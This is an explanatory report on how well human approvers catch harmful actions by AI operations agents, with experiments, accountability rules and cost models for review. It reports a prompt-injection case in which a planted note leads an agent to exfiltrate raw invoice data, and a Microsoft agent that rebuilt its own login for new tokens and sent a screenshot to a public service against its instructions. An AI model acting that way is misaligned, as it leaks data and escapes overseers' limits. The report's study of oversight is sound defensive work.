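Some harmful requests contain nothing suspicious. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Text planted in a note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only this step has no reason to refuse. Similarly, an approver who sees only a request to restore a route cannot tell that a security engineer removed it on purpose.

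### What a fairly good reviewer achieves

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer stops 60% of the harmful ones, wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, and spends 30 seconds on each:

- harmful actions stopped: 10 × 0.60 = 6, so 4 go ahead
- sound actions refused: 990 × 0.02 ≈ 20
- share of refusals that are right: 6 ÷ (6 + 20) ≈ 23%
- time: 1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours 20 minutes

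The reviewer spends a full working day to prevent six harmful actions. Fewer than a quarter of the refusals are correct because, as with Jing's policy gate, harmful requests are rare.

The 60% in the example is close to one measured result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending emails and booking travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who reviewed each action separately spent only about eight seconds on each decision and blocked 59.6% of these seven. But they also refused 5.9% of the necessary actions, nearly three times the rate in the example. At that rate, the reviewer would refuse about 58 sound actions, and fewer than one refusal in ten would be right.

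### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much lower catch rate. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

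Testers stopped the planted command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start.

With the same rate of wrong refusals as before, these catch rates would give the following results for 1,000 requests:

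| Catch rate | Harmful actions that go ahead, of 10 | Share of refusals that are right | Share of all requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 23% | 97.4% |
| 13.6% | 8 to 9 | 6% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 9 to 10 | 2% | 98.0% |

The approval rate in the last column hardly changes, so a company that tracks only how often its engineers approve requests can't tell a fairly good reviewer from one who stops almost nothing.

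Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a wrong approval couldn't damage anything they cared about. People may be more careful with their own database. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the requests that caused real accidents often looked reasonable, which should make them harder to catch.

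### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations instead of looking for independent evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports something like it in 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

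Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. An approver's stated confidence would therefore be a poor indicator of whether they had missed a problem, and the time they spent on the request might be a better one.

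People also tend to miss deliberate deception. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised the agent helping them.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including the hardest cases, to the operator. But operators build the skill for hard cases by doing the ordinary work that the machine now does, so automation leaves them with harder work and less practice for it.

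Suppose an agent restores missing network routes for a year while engineers approve each repair. Then it proposes to restore a route that someone removed to isolate an intruder. To recognize the danger, an engineer has to know how traffic normally moves through that network and why someone might cut it off. Engineers used to learn this by repairing routes themselves, but the agent now does those repairs.

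Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit the argument. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so skill at the underlying work seems to matter more than practice at supervising. But the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and it couldn't show whether anyone's skill had declined, though one participant in the researchers' earlier interviews said "my coding skills are getting rusty".

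### How people approve requests in everyday use

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason for automating approvals and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and the fairly good reviewer in the example also approves 97%. Stronger evidence of fatigue is that, by June, 62% of Claude Code's users had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

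Developers also admit to approving requests without reading them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action. About 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and outside tools. Changes to infrastructure, databases and production settings, the type closest to cloud operations, fell within that range.

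Wu and colleagues found little sign that people are more careful when more is at stake. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

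*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results. Of 107 practitioners, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more rights. These figures are self-reported, and the results from the planted commands suggest that people may overstate how careful they are.

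Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This approach can work when an agent spends twenty minutes writing unreleased code, but it offers little protection against a command like the one at PocketOS, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

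All these figures come from coding or everyday office and personal tasks. Bilal and colleagues class findings from other fields as "transferred" evidence, which should not be treated as validated for an operations agent that can change live systems. An on-call engineer may see five requests in a night rather than fifty in an hour, and may know the system well, but may also be tired, hurried and unfamiliar with the fault.

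### Has approval become a formality?

Critics argue that companies keep requiring approval after it has stopped protecting anything. In *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a TechRadar opinion article, Markus Nispel of the network equipment maker Extreme Networks says approval can become "a ritual without meaning" because people stop expecting to intervene as systems prove reliable and alerts multiply. He adds that when something goes wrong, the approval doesn't settle who was responsible. He would have people set the agent's limits and review its results afterwards.

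*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) partly supports this. It found that 15 of 21 systems used approval during a task, and it rated this kind of control the most burdensome for users.

Reviewing results afterwards has weaknesses too. It comes too late to stop an irreversible deletion, and people who skim a request may also skim a later summary of forty actions. In Nispel's own example, an engineer reads the logs of a badly built agent and misses three extra changes. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, though nothing in its experiment suggests that an ordinary approval prompt is enough.

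### Asking less often

If each approval request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, a company could save that attention for important requests by not sending the rest. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 coding actions and a simulated reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer had to check every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so it shows how sending fewer requests could help, but not how much it would help real reviewers.

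In Yan's experiment with human participants, fewer approval prompts didn't help people block actions that went beyond the task. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 60% in the group asked to approve every action. When a prompt about such an action did appear, they approved it 67% of the time, against 40% in the other group. Participants spent only about two minutes in total setting rules and answering prompts, which is too short for much fatigue to build up, so the experiment is weak evidence about a long shift. But it shows that reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people read them.

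A company that asks for human approval less often also has to decide which requests matter. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45.

### Showing the effect and the way back

Better requests have the most direct experimental support. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of an approval screen for office tasks. Each person judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe:

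| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Sound requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

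Most of the gain came from giving people more information. The final improvement, from the log to the statement of effect, may be due to chance. With only 20 people per screen, the plausible effect ranges from a large improvement to a slight worsening. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than an engineer whose agent is nearly always right.

The better screens take longer to review and lead to more wrong refusals. For 1,000 requests, the last version would take about nine hours instead of four and a half, and at the volunteers' rates the reviewer would refuse about 140 sound actions instead of 80. A company can accept this for a few important requests but hardly for all of them.

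For the missing route, a fuller request might contain:

- **Action:** add a route from the shop's network to its gateway.
- **Effect:** every server in that network can reach the internet again.
- **Recent history:** a security engineer deleted this route 40 minutes ago.
- **Way back:** delete the route again, which takes seconds but doesn't recall any data sent in the meantime.

The third line would probably make the engineer stop and call a colleague. That line should come from the cloud's own log, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will also describe it wrongly. Hossain and colleagues built their statements from a separate record of the agent's actions, not the agent's own account. Their monitor detected 89% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would get no warning about the other 11%.

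Practitioners want to see whether they can reverse an action, and Salerno and colleagues recommend making this clearer. Neither they nor Hossain and colleagues tested whether this information alone raises the catch rate. It could lower it if approvers become less careful when they see the word "reversible". PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both believed they could restore their data from backups, but they lost access to the backups along with the databases.

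### Approving plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They evidently read plans more critically, but they don't necessarily catch more harm, because they may reject a plan for being slow, clumsy or not what they wanted.

There is still some reason to think that people judge plans better than commands. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had picked a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the agent's direction and approach, which a single command usually does not. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview of the plan and a separate confirmation for each irreversible step. It gives no test results for this design, but the separate confirmation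 would address the main weakness of plan approval, which is that one "yes" can authorise a dangerous step in the middle of a long list.

### Requiring two people

For rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting a customer database, a company can require two approvals. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 50% of developers already required additional human review for high-risk changes. None of the experiments described here tested a second approver, so the likely gain has to come from the same arithmetic as for two reviewing agents. If their mistakes are independent, two people who each miss 40% of harmful actions both miss only 16%. But if each misses 86.4%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, both miss

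0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 75%.

Two inattentive reviewers therefore still let three-quarters of the harmful actions through. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both read the same uninformative request, or if each assumes the other has checked it. Atlassian's engineers reviewed the script that deleted 883 sites, but nobody checked the list of identifiers. A second approver adds more when the two check different things, such as one checking the command and the other looking up who uses the system it would change.

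### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company can measure its own catch rate by mixing harmless fake requests with real ones, as Anthropic's research company did. The software must prevent approved fakes from running, and the fakes should resemble plausible mistakes, since an obviously absurd command tests only whether engineers are paying any attention. The test needs many fakes, because an engineer who catches 6 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A small team may need to combine its engineers' results, which also makes the test feel less like a trap for individuals.

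Planted errors might improve attention as well as measure it, but the evidence is mixed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The effect of a visible failure seems to fade quickly, although these numbers are small.

The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before that and 51% afterwards. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group without feedback. Even so, a company that plants errors should tell engineers soon afterwards which ones they missed, since they can't judge this from their own confidence.

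## Who is accountable for an agent's changes, and what do rules require?

An approval click records who said yes, but it doesn't settle who has to answer for the result. Suppose the repair agent at an online shop proposes at 02:00 to restore a missing route. The on-call engineer approves, and an intruder whom a security engineer had cut off that evening copies the addresses of 40,000 shoppers. Five parties had some part in the change:

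| Party | What it could have done differently | Whom it mainly answers to |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineer who approved** | Checked who had removed the route | The employer, under internal rules |
| **The agent's owner at the shop** | Ruled out such repairs during a security incident | The employer |
| **The shop, as cloud customer** | Set narrower limits, or told the on-call engineer about the intruder | Shoppers and data protection authorities, by law |
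| **The cloud provider** | Shown the route's history in the approval request | The shop, as far as the contract goes |
| **The model's developer** | Trained the model to ask why a route is missing | Its own customers, by contract |

The shop has the heaviest duties. Under EU data protection law, it must generally report such a leak to the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it, whether a person, a script or an agent opened the route.

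The engineer's click is weaker evidence than it looks. Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, discuss this in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post. They want logs to provide non-repudiation, meaning a record good enough that people cannot later deny having authorised an action. Engineers undermine this when they click "allow" by reflex. The shop's log would prove that the engineer approved the route, but not that the engineer knew about the intruder.

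Companies also disagree about who should own an agent. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio argues that the business leader who approved the agent's use should own the outcome, while the security chief owns its limits and the means of stopping it (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). This makes the person who benefits from the agent responsible for the risk, but a head of online sales, for example, would probably struggle to judge a change to a route table. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in the same article, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At the other respondents' companies, a named owner might be unable to find out what the agent did.

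### What the cloud contract says

Cloud providers divide responsibility for security with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. The provider looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs the service, while the customer looks after its own data, settings and permissions. A provider's agent falls partly on each side of this division, because the provider controls its behaviour and the customer controls its role.

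Under AWS's terms, the customer bears most of the consequences. AWS's Responsible AI Policy, last updated in January 2025, makes customers and their end users responsible for "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use of its AI services. The shop would therefore be responsible for the restored route, and for an outage that its agent should have repaired but didn't.

AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for configuring and backing up their accounts. It also treats them as having taken any action they permit "any person or entity" to take. A lawyer could argue that an AI agent is neither, but the AI policy mostly rules out that argument. Clauses of this type are not unusual. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, has found them on 297 platforms.

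In August 2026 AWS extended its indemnity for generative AI to its operations agent, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The indemnity is a promise to cover a customer's legal losses from claims that AI output infringes intellectual property, so it does not insure against a bad repair. It could help a shop whose agent wrote a script that resembled someone else's code, but it would not cover losses from the leaked addresses.

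AWS requires human oversight in one situation, when customers use its AI for "consequential decisions", which affect a person's rights, health or safety. These customers must assess the risks and put suitable oversight and testing in place. AWS's examples include medical diagnosis and hiring. Restoring a shop's route is very different from these, but a hospital that lets an agent restart its patient records system should probably assume the clause applies.

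These terms bind AWS and its customer. The shoppers never signed them, so they can still bring claims against anyone the law makes liable.

### Could the agent's maker be liable?

Nandakumara says that courts and regulators have been consistent and that "the vendor is never the answer". The best-known case supports only part of this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given the passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the claim was against the airline, so the tribunal had no reason to decide what the chatbot's maker might owe.

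The EU's new product liability directive holds software makers, including makers of AI systems, liable for damage from defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so PocketOS could not have claimed for the loss of its booking database. A person might have a claim if a defective agent destroyed their family photographs.

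US federal law has no equivalent for AI agents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Even if Congress passed it, it might not cover the shop's case. The shoppers look like third parties, but the shop may not count as one, because it chose to run the agent. The developer could also argue that the action was intended, since an engineer had approved it.

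### What official guidance asks for

The most specific official advice comes from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It has no legal force. The agencies advise companies to:

- decide for themselves which actions need approval, and never leave that decision to the agent;
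- require a person's approval before any high-impact action, such as a system reset, the deletion of critical records or network egress (traffic leaving the network);
- hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it;
- issue just-in-time credentials for privileged actions;
- stop agents from changing their own rights;
- assign responsibility for errors clearly.

Restoring the shop's route opens a way out of the network, so the agencies would presumably want a person to approve it. They recommend human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, but only agreement among agents for moderate ones. Relying on agreement alone is doubtful if the agents are all missing the same rule. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of this would rule out most repairs to live systems and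 make much of their advice on privileged actions unnecessary.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) went further in its advice to individuals, recommending that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. NIST's staff worry more about approval fatigue and point to approved "flight plans" as one way to ask for approval less often. The low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment supports NIST's preference for fewer prompts.

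NIST's project on agents is at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that they received over 600 formal responses. The project is meant to produce a voluntary practice guide.

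Another NIST document, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to apply to their systems. One long-standing control requires agencies to review proposed changes and approve or reject them, but lets each agency decide which types of change this covers. NIST plans overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular technologies. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. The only overlay it outlines is for predictive AI. (The title follows a September executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) Until the agent overlays appear, federal agencies have to apply the general controls to their AI agents as best they can.

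OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, covers agents in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The third risk on the list is the abuse of identity and privilege. To counter it, OWASP recommends short-lived, narrow credentials and human approval for high-privilege or irreversible actions. The ninth is the exploitation of people's trust in agents, which can make human approval fail, for example when someone approves an action because the explanation for it was persuasive. The list is voluntary, though a customer can require it in a contract.

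An ISACA article is stricter than any of these. It recommends requiring human approval for configuration changes, system modifications, password resets, mass deletions and changes to anyone's access. Almost every cloud repair is a configuration change, so a company that followed this advice would almost never let an agent repair anything alone. The article is one practitioner's recommendation, not an auditing standard.

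### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each action. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, is the only use for which it generally requires two people to confirm a result.

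An operations agent could be high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services and data centres. The Act defines safety components narrowly, so privileged access to a cloud does not by itself make an agent one. A safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, and the infrastructure can function without it. The Act's example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Components used only for cyber security do not qualify.

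An agent that restores routes or restarts applications therefore probably falls outside the duty, even if thousands of businesses depend on the systems it changes. A company could bring such an agent under the duty by giving it a new purpose. If the company put a general operations agent in charge of a data centre's fire protection, the company could take on the maker's legal duties as well as a user's.

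The duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for this group of uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery.

### The named person at a bank

Nandakumara advises companies not to run an agent in production unless they can name its owner, and says that financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person. For most companies this is a vendor's advice, but for banks part of it is law, under rules that legislators wrote without agents in mind.

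Under the UK's senior managers regime, each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities, and at larger firms one of them is responsible for technology and internal operations. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018, many TSB Bank customers lost access to their accounts after the bank moved to a new computer system. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to check that a supplier was ready. The supplier's assurances were not enough, and a manager who hands changes to a provider's agent is in a similar position.

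Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which the regulator APRA runs jointly with the country's securities regulator, also requires firms to name accountable executives. An executive who fails in their duties under the regime can lose part of their bonus, and the regulators can disqualify them.

Neither regime specifies whether a person must approve each change. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, comes closer by requiring firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their systems. Detailed rules under the Act require whoever approves a change to be independent of whoever requests it or carries it out. They also let firms approve emergency changes afterwards, so a bank can make some urgent repairs at night before they are approved, but this exception doesn't cover routine work.

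### What auditors already test

Auditors have checked changes to computer systems since long before AI agents. US law requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and at the larger ones an outside auditor tests them too. Many cloud companies also commission a SOC 2 report, a voluntary audit that their customers often insist on, which covers how they authorise, test and approve changes. In both cases the test of change control usually runs like this:

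1. The auditor obtains a full list of changes to the live system, ideally from the control plane's log and not from the team's own tickets.
2. The auditor picks a sample, often about 25.
3. For each change, the auditor looks for a request, a test result and an approval dated before the change.
4. The auditor checks that the approver was someone other than the person who made the change.

Agents complicate the last two steps. If an engineer asks an agent for a repair and then approves it, the log shows two identities but only one human judgment, and an auditor could reasonably call that a failure of separation of duties. A sample of 25 also says little about an agent that makes 5,000 changes. If 1% of them, or 50, lacked approval, the chance that the sample would contain none of those is

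0.99²⁵ ≈ 78%.

Fixed rules are easier to audit than a language model that judges requests. If a policy gate blocks every route outside one table, the auditor can try one permitted and one forbidden request, then check that nobody changed the rule during the year. The same test proves much less about a language model because its answers can vary.

In change control, many companies also approve "standard changes" in advance instead of each time. These are low-risk, routine changes with a documented procedure. Bounded autonomy can fit this category if the company writes down the limits, someone with authority approves them, and the log shows that every change stayed within them. An agent that chooses different commands each night isn't following a documented procedure, so something outside the agent has to enforce one.

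### The same repair under each rule

The rules give different answers when an agent wants to restore the shop's route at 02:00, or a similar route at a bank or a government agency:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does a person have to approve first? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from the cyber agencies | Nobody | Yes, since the route lets traffic out |
| ISACA's article | Nobody | Yes, as for any configuration change |
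| NIST's SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Yes, unless the agency has exempted this type of change |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms in the EU | Normally yes, but afterwards in an emergency |
| UK and Australian accountability regimes | Financial firms and their named executives | Not specified; the executive must have taken reasonable steps |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Probably not, because the agent is unlikely to be high-risk |
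| AWS's terms | AWS's customers | No, but the customer is responsible either way |

The strictest instructions are not legally binding, so an ordinary online shop can largely choose the level of oversight for this repair. Data protection law still requires it to keep shoppers' addresses reasonably secure.

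## When should people stay in direct control?

A company that can choose its level of oversight has to decide which changes people should control directly, either by making the changes themselves (the read-only level) or by approving each one before the agent runs it (per-action approval). Companies that build and run these agents disagree about when direct control is worth the delay.

### Four positions

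As of December 2026, AWS has a person approve every change that its operations agent makes. The best argument for this is that nobody can list in advance every circumstance that makes an ordinary change dangerous. In the example of the missing route, the on-call engineer may know that a colleague removed it to cut off an intruder, while a rule written months earlier may not allow for such a case. Mistakes also do more harm as the agent is given more freedom. Bilal and colleagues offer a design rule, not based on measurement, that an agent limited to giving advice mainly wastes time and misleads people when it is wrong, while one that can act may make an unsafe change that takes a while to reverse.

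Google gives an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a scale from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the agent handles a whole incident. An agent that makes changes starts at L2, where a person approves each plan. It moves to L3, where it acts alone in well-defined situations, only after sustained success in tests. AI Operator, Google's agent for its own services, works at L3 on minor incidents and at L2 on critical operations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend expanding autonomy step by step.

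The argument for Google's approach is that evidence builds up for each kind of repair, so an engineer who approves the three-hundredth identical restart adds very little. It is less clear how much time the extra autonomy saves, because the paper gives no figure for repairs made without approval. Its figures are for tools that help engineers investigate. In Google's A/B tests, which compare incidents handled with and without a tool, showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Google credits a fuller investigation tool with a cut of about 44% on the incidents that tool supports.

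Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, assumes that "the agent will eventually do the wrong thing". Mehta manages engineers at Microsoft, where Azure SRE Agent misbehaved in several ways without being attacked. When its GitHub token expired during a test, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse. Although its instructions prohibited it, the agent also sent a test screenshot to a free public service to extract the text, because the network didn't block the connection.

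Mehta argues that better models will make such mistakes less often, but that each mistake could still do as much damage. Microsoft therefore moved its controls out of the agent's reach. Code that the agent writes now runs on an isolated machine that blocks outgoing connections by default, and the code uses credentials without ever holding them.

Others would replace routine human review with automatic checks, and the low catch rates support this proposal. Anthropic's automatic checker, for example, stopped far more of the planted commands than human testers did. Papapanagiotou and colleagues make a similar case about code. They expect engineers to face four to ten times as much of it, and argue that reviewers who read every line will tire and approve by habit. They would have people review designs and policies instead. The comparison with cloud repairs is imperfect, because a team can test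 code again after review and release it gradually, while a command to a live system usually takes effect at once.

In practice, these positions are fairly close. Microsoft and Google keep human review for the most consequential actions, and Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes production changes. Despite the title of Mehta's post, Microsoft's production rule in August 2026 was strict. The agent could read freely, but every change needed approval and deletions were prohibited. The main disagreement is over changes such as restarting a server, adding capacity or moving traffic away from a machine. Mehta calls this the least settled part of Microsoft's design.

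### When does a review pay for itself?

A team can estimate whether approving such a change is worth the cost. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, c the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss if a harmful action runs, D the cost of the delay and R the cost of the reviewer's time. A review prevents an average loss of p × c × L, so it pays when

p × c × L > D + R

Suppose p is 1% and c is 50%. Each review delays the repair by ten minutes, at $500 a minute, and takes $50 of an engineer's time, so D + R = $5,050.

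- If a harmful action would cost $2 million, a review prevents 0.01 × 0.50 × $2,000,000 = $10,000 on average, so it pays.
- If a harmful action would cost $5,000, a review prevents only $25 on average, so it doesn't pay.
- If a harmful action would cost $2 million but the reviewer catches only 10%, a review prevents $2,000, so it doesn't pay either.

When a mistake costs $5,000, the agent can act alone, because its mistakes cost an average of only $50 per action. When a mistake costs $2 million and the reviewer is poor, an unsupervised agent would cost an average of $20,000 per action. The team should then take away the agent's right to act and have an engineer make the change. Suppose this takes half an hour, which costs $15,000 in delay and $150 in wages, and the engineer makes a harmful mistake once in 1,000 changes. The average costs per action are:

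| | Agent acts alone | Agent acts after approval | Engineer makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L = $2 million, c = 50%** | $20,000 | **$15,050** | $17,150 |
| **L = $5,000, c = 50%** | **$50** | $5,075 | $15,155 |
| **L = $2 million, c = 10%** | $20,000 | $23,050 | **$17,150** |

These figures are invented, and the last column depends on the engineer being ten times as reliable as the agent. If both were wrong 1% of the time, the engineer's cost in the $2 million cases would rise to $35,150. Human administrators did far better than automated systems in *DBA-Bench*, but that test used difficult database faults rather than routine changes.

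*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. The rule implies that no single confidence threshold suits every decision, because losses and review costs differ, and that a review is never worthwhile if it costs more than the possible loss. In the $5,000 example, a $5,050 review would waste money even if every proposal were harmful and the reviewer caught them all, although an agent that bad should not be making changes.

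### What the rule leaves out

The rule leaves out the cost of refusing sound repairs. If an engineer refuses a sound repair and then spends half an hour making it by hand, the refusal costs about $15,000. In the first $2 million example, the review has a net benefit of $4,950. That benefit disappears if the reviewer refuses one sound repair in three, since 0.99 × 1/3 × $15,000 = $4,950. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found a break-even point of this kind in an environmental application, where the reviewer had to be correct about 93% of the time.

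The rule also treats each review separately, although requests tend to arrive together during a large outage. Suppose six repairs are waiting for one engineer and each minute of delay costs $500 per repair. A ten-minute review of the first repair delays the other five, which adds $25,000 to the cost of that review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models such queues and concludes that reviewers should be more selective when they have less time.

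Errors can build on each other too. If an agent misreads a fault and then takes five more actions based on that mistake, the total damage may be far greater than six independent mistakes would cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a cost model. When an action's expected harm is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, the best policy in the model is to review about a fifth of actions, whereas simply comparing harm with cost would favour reviewing none. When the expected harm is four-fifths of the review cost, the best policy is to review almost everything. The model assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, so it overstates how much real reviewers can help.

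Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the business, then over 500 actions the chance of ruin is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Some actions could cause harm that the time an AI agent saves on other actions can't make up for. A company should remove the agent's permission to take those actions, however favourable the average result looks.

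Finally, a team has to estimate p and c, and optimism about reviewers can distort the result. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for deciding which of an agent's cases go to a person. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 policies met their reliability target only by sending every case to a person.

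### Which actions need a person?

How risky a command is depends on more than its name. Mehta proposes judging the operation, its target and the evidence for it together. Risk also depends on timing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that moving traffic away from a group of servers may be low-risk in normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak.

The following levels are judgments based on the decision rule and the accidents described earlier:

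| Action or situation | Suggested oversight level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database, disk or backup | Read-only | The loss may be permanent, and waiting rarely costs much |
| Changing identities or their rights | Read-only | A mistake can remove every other limit |
| Changing a shared network | Per-action approval by someone who knows the network | One mistake can reach every application |
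| Altering or exporting customer data | Read-only | Nobody can recall copied data |
| A fault the team has not seen before | Read-only, then per-action approval | The chance of a wrong repair is high and unknown |
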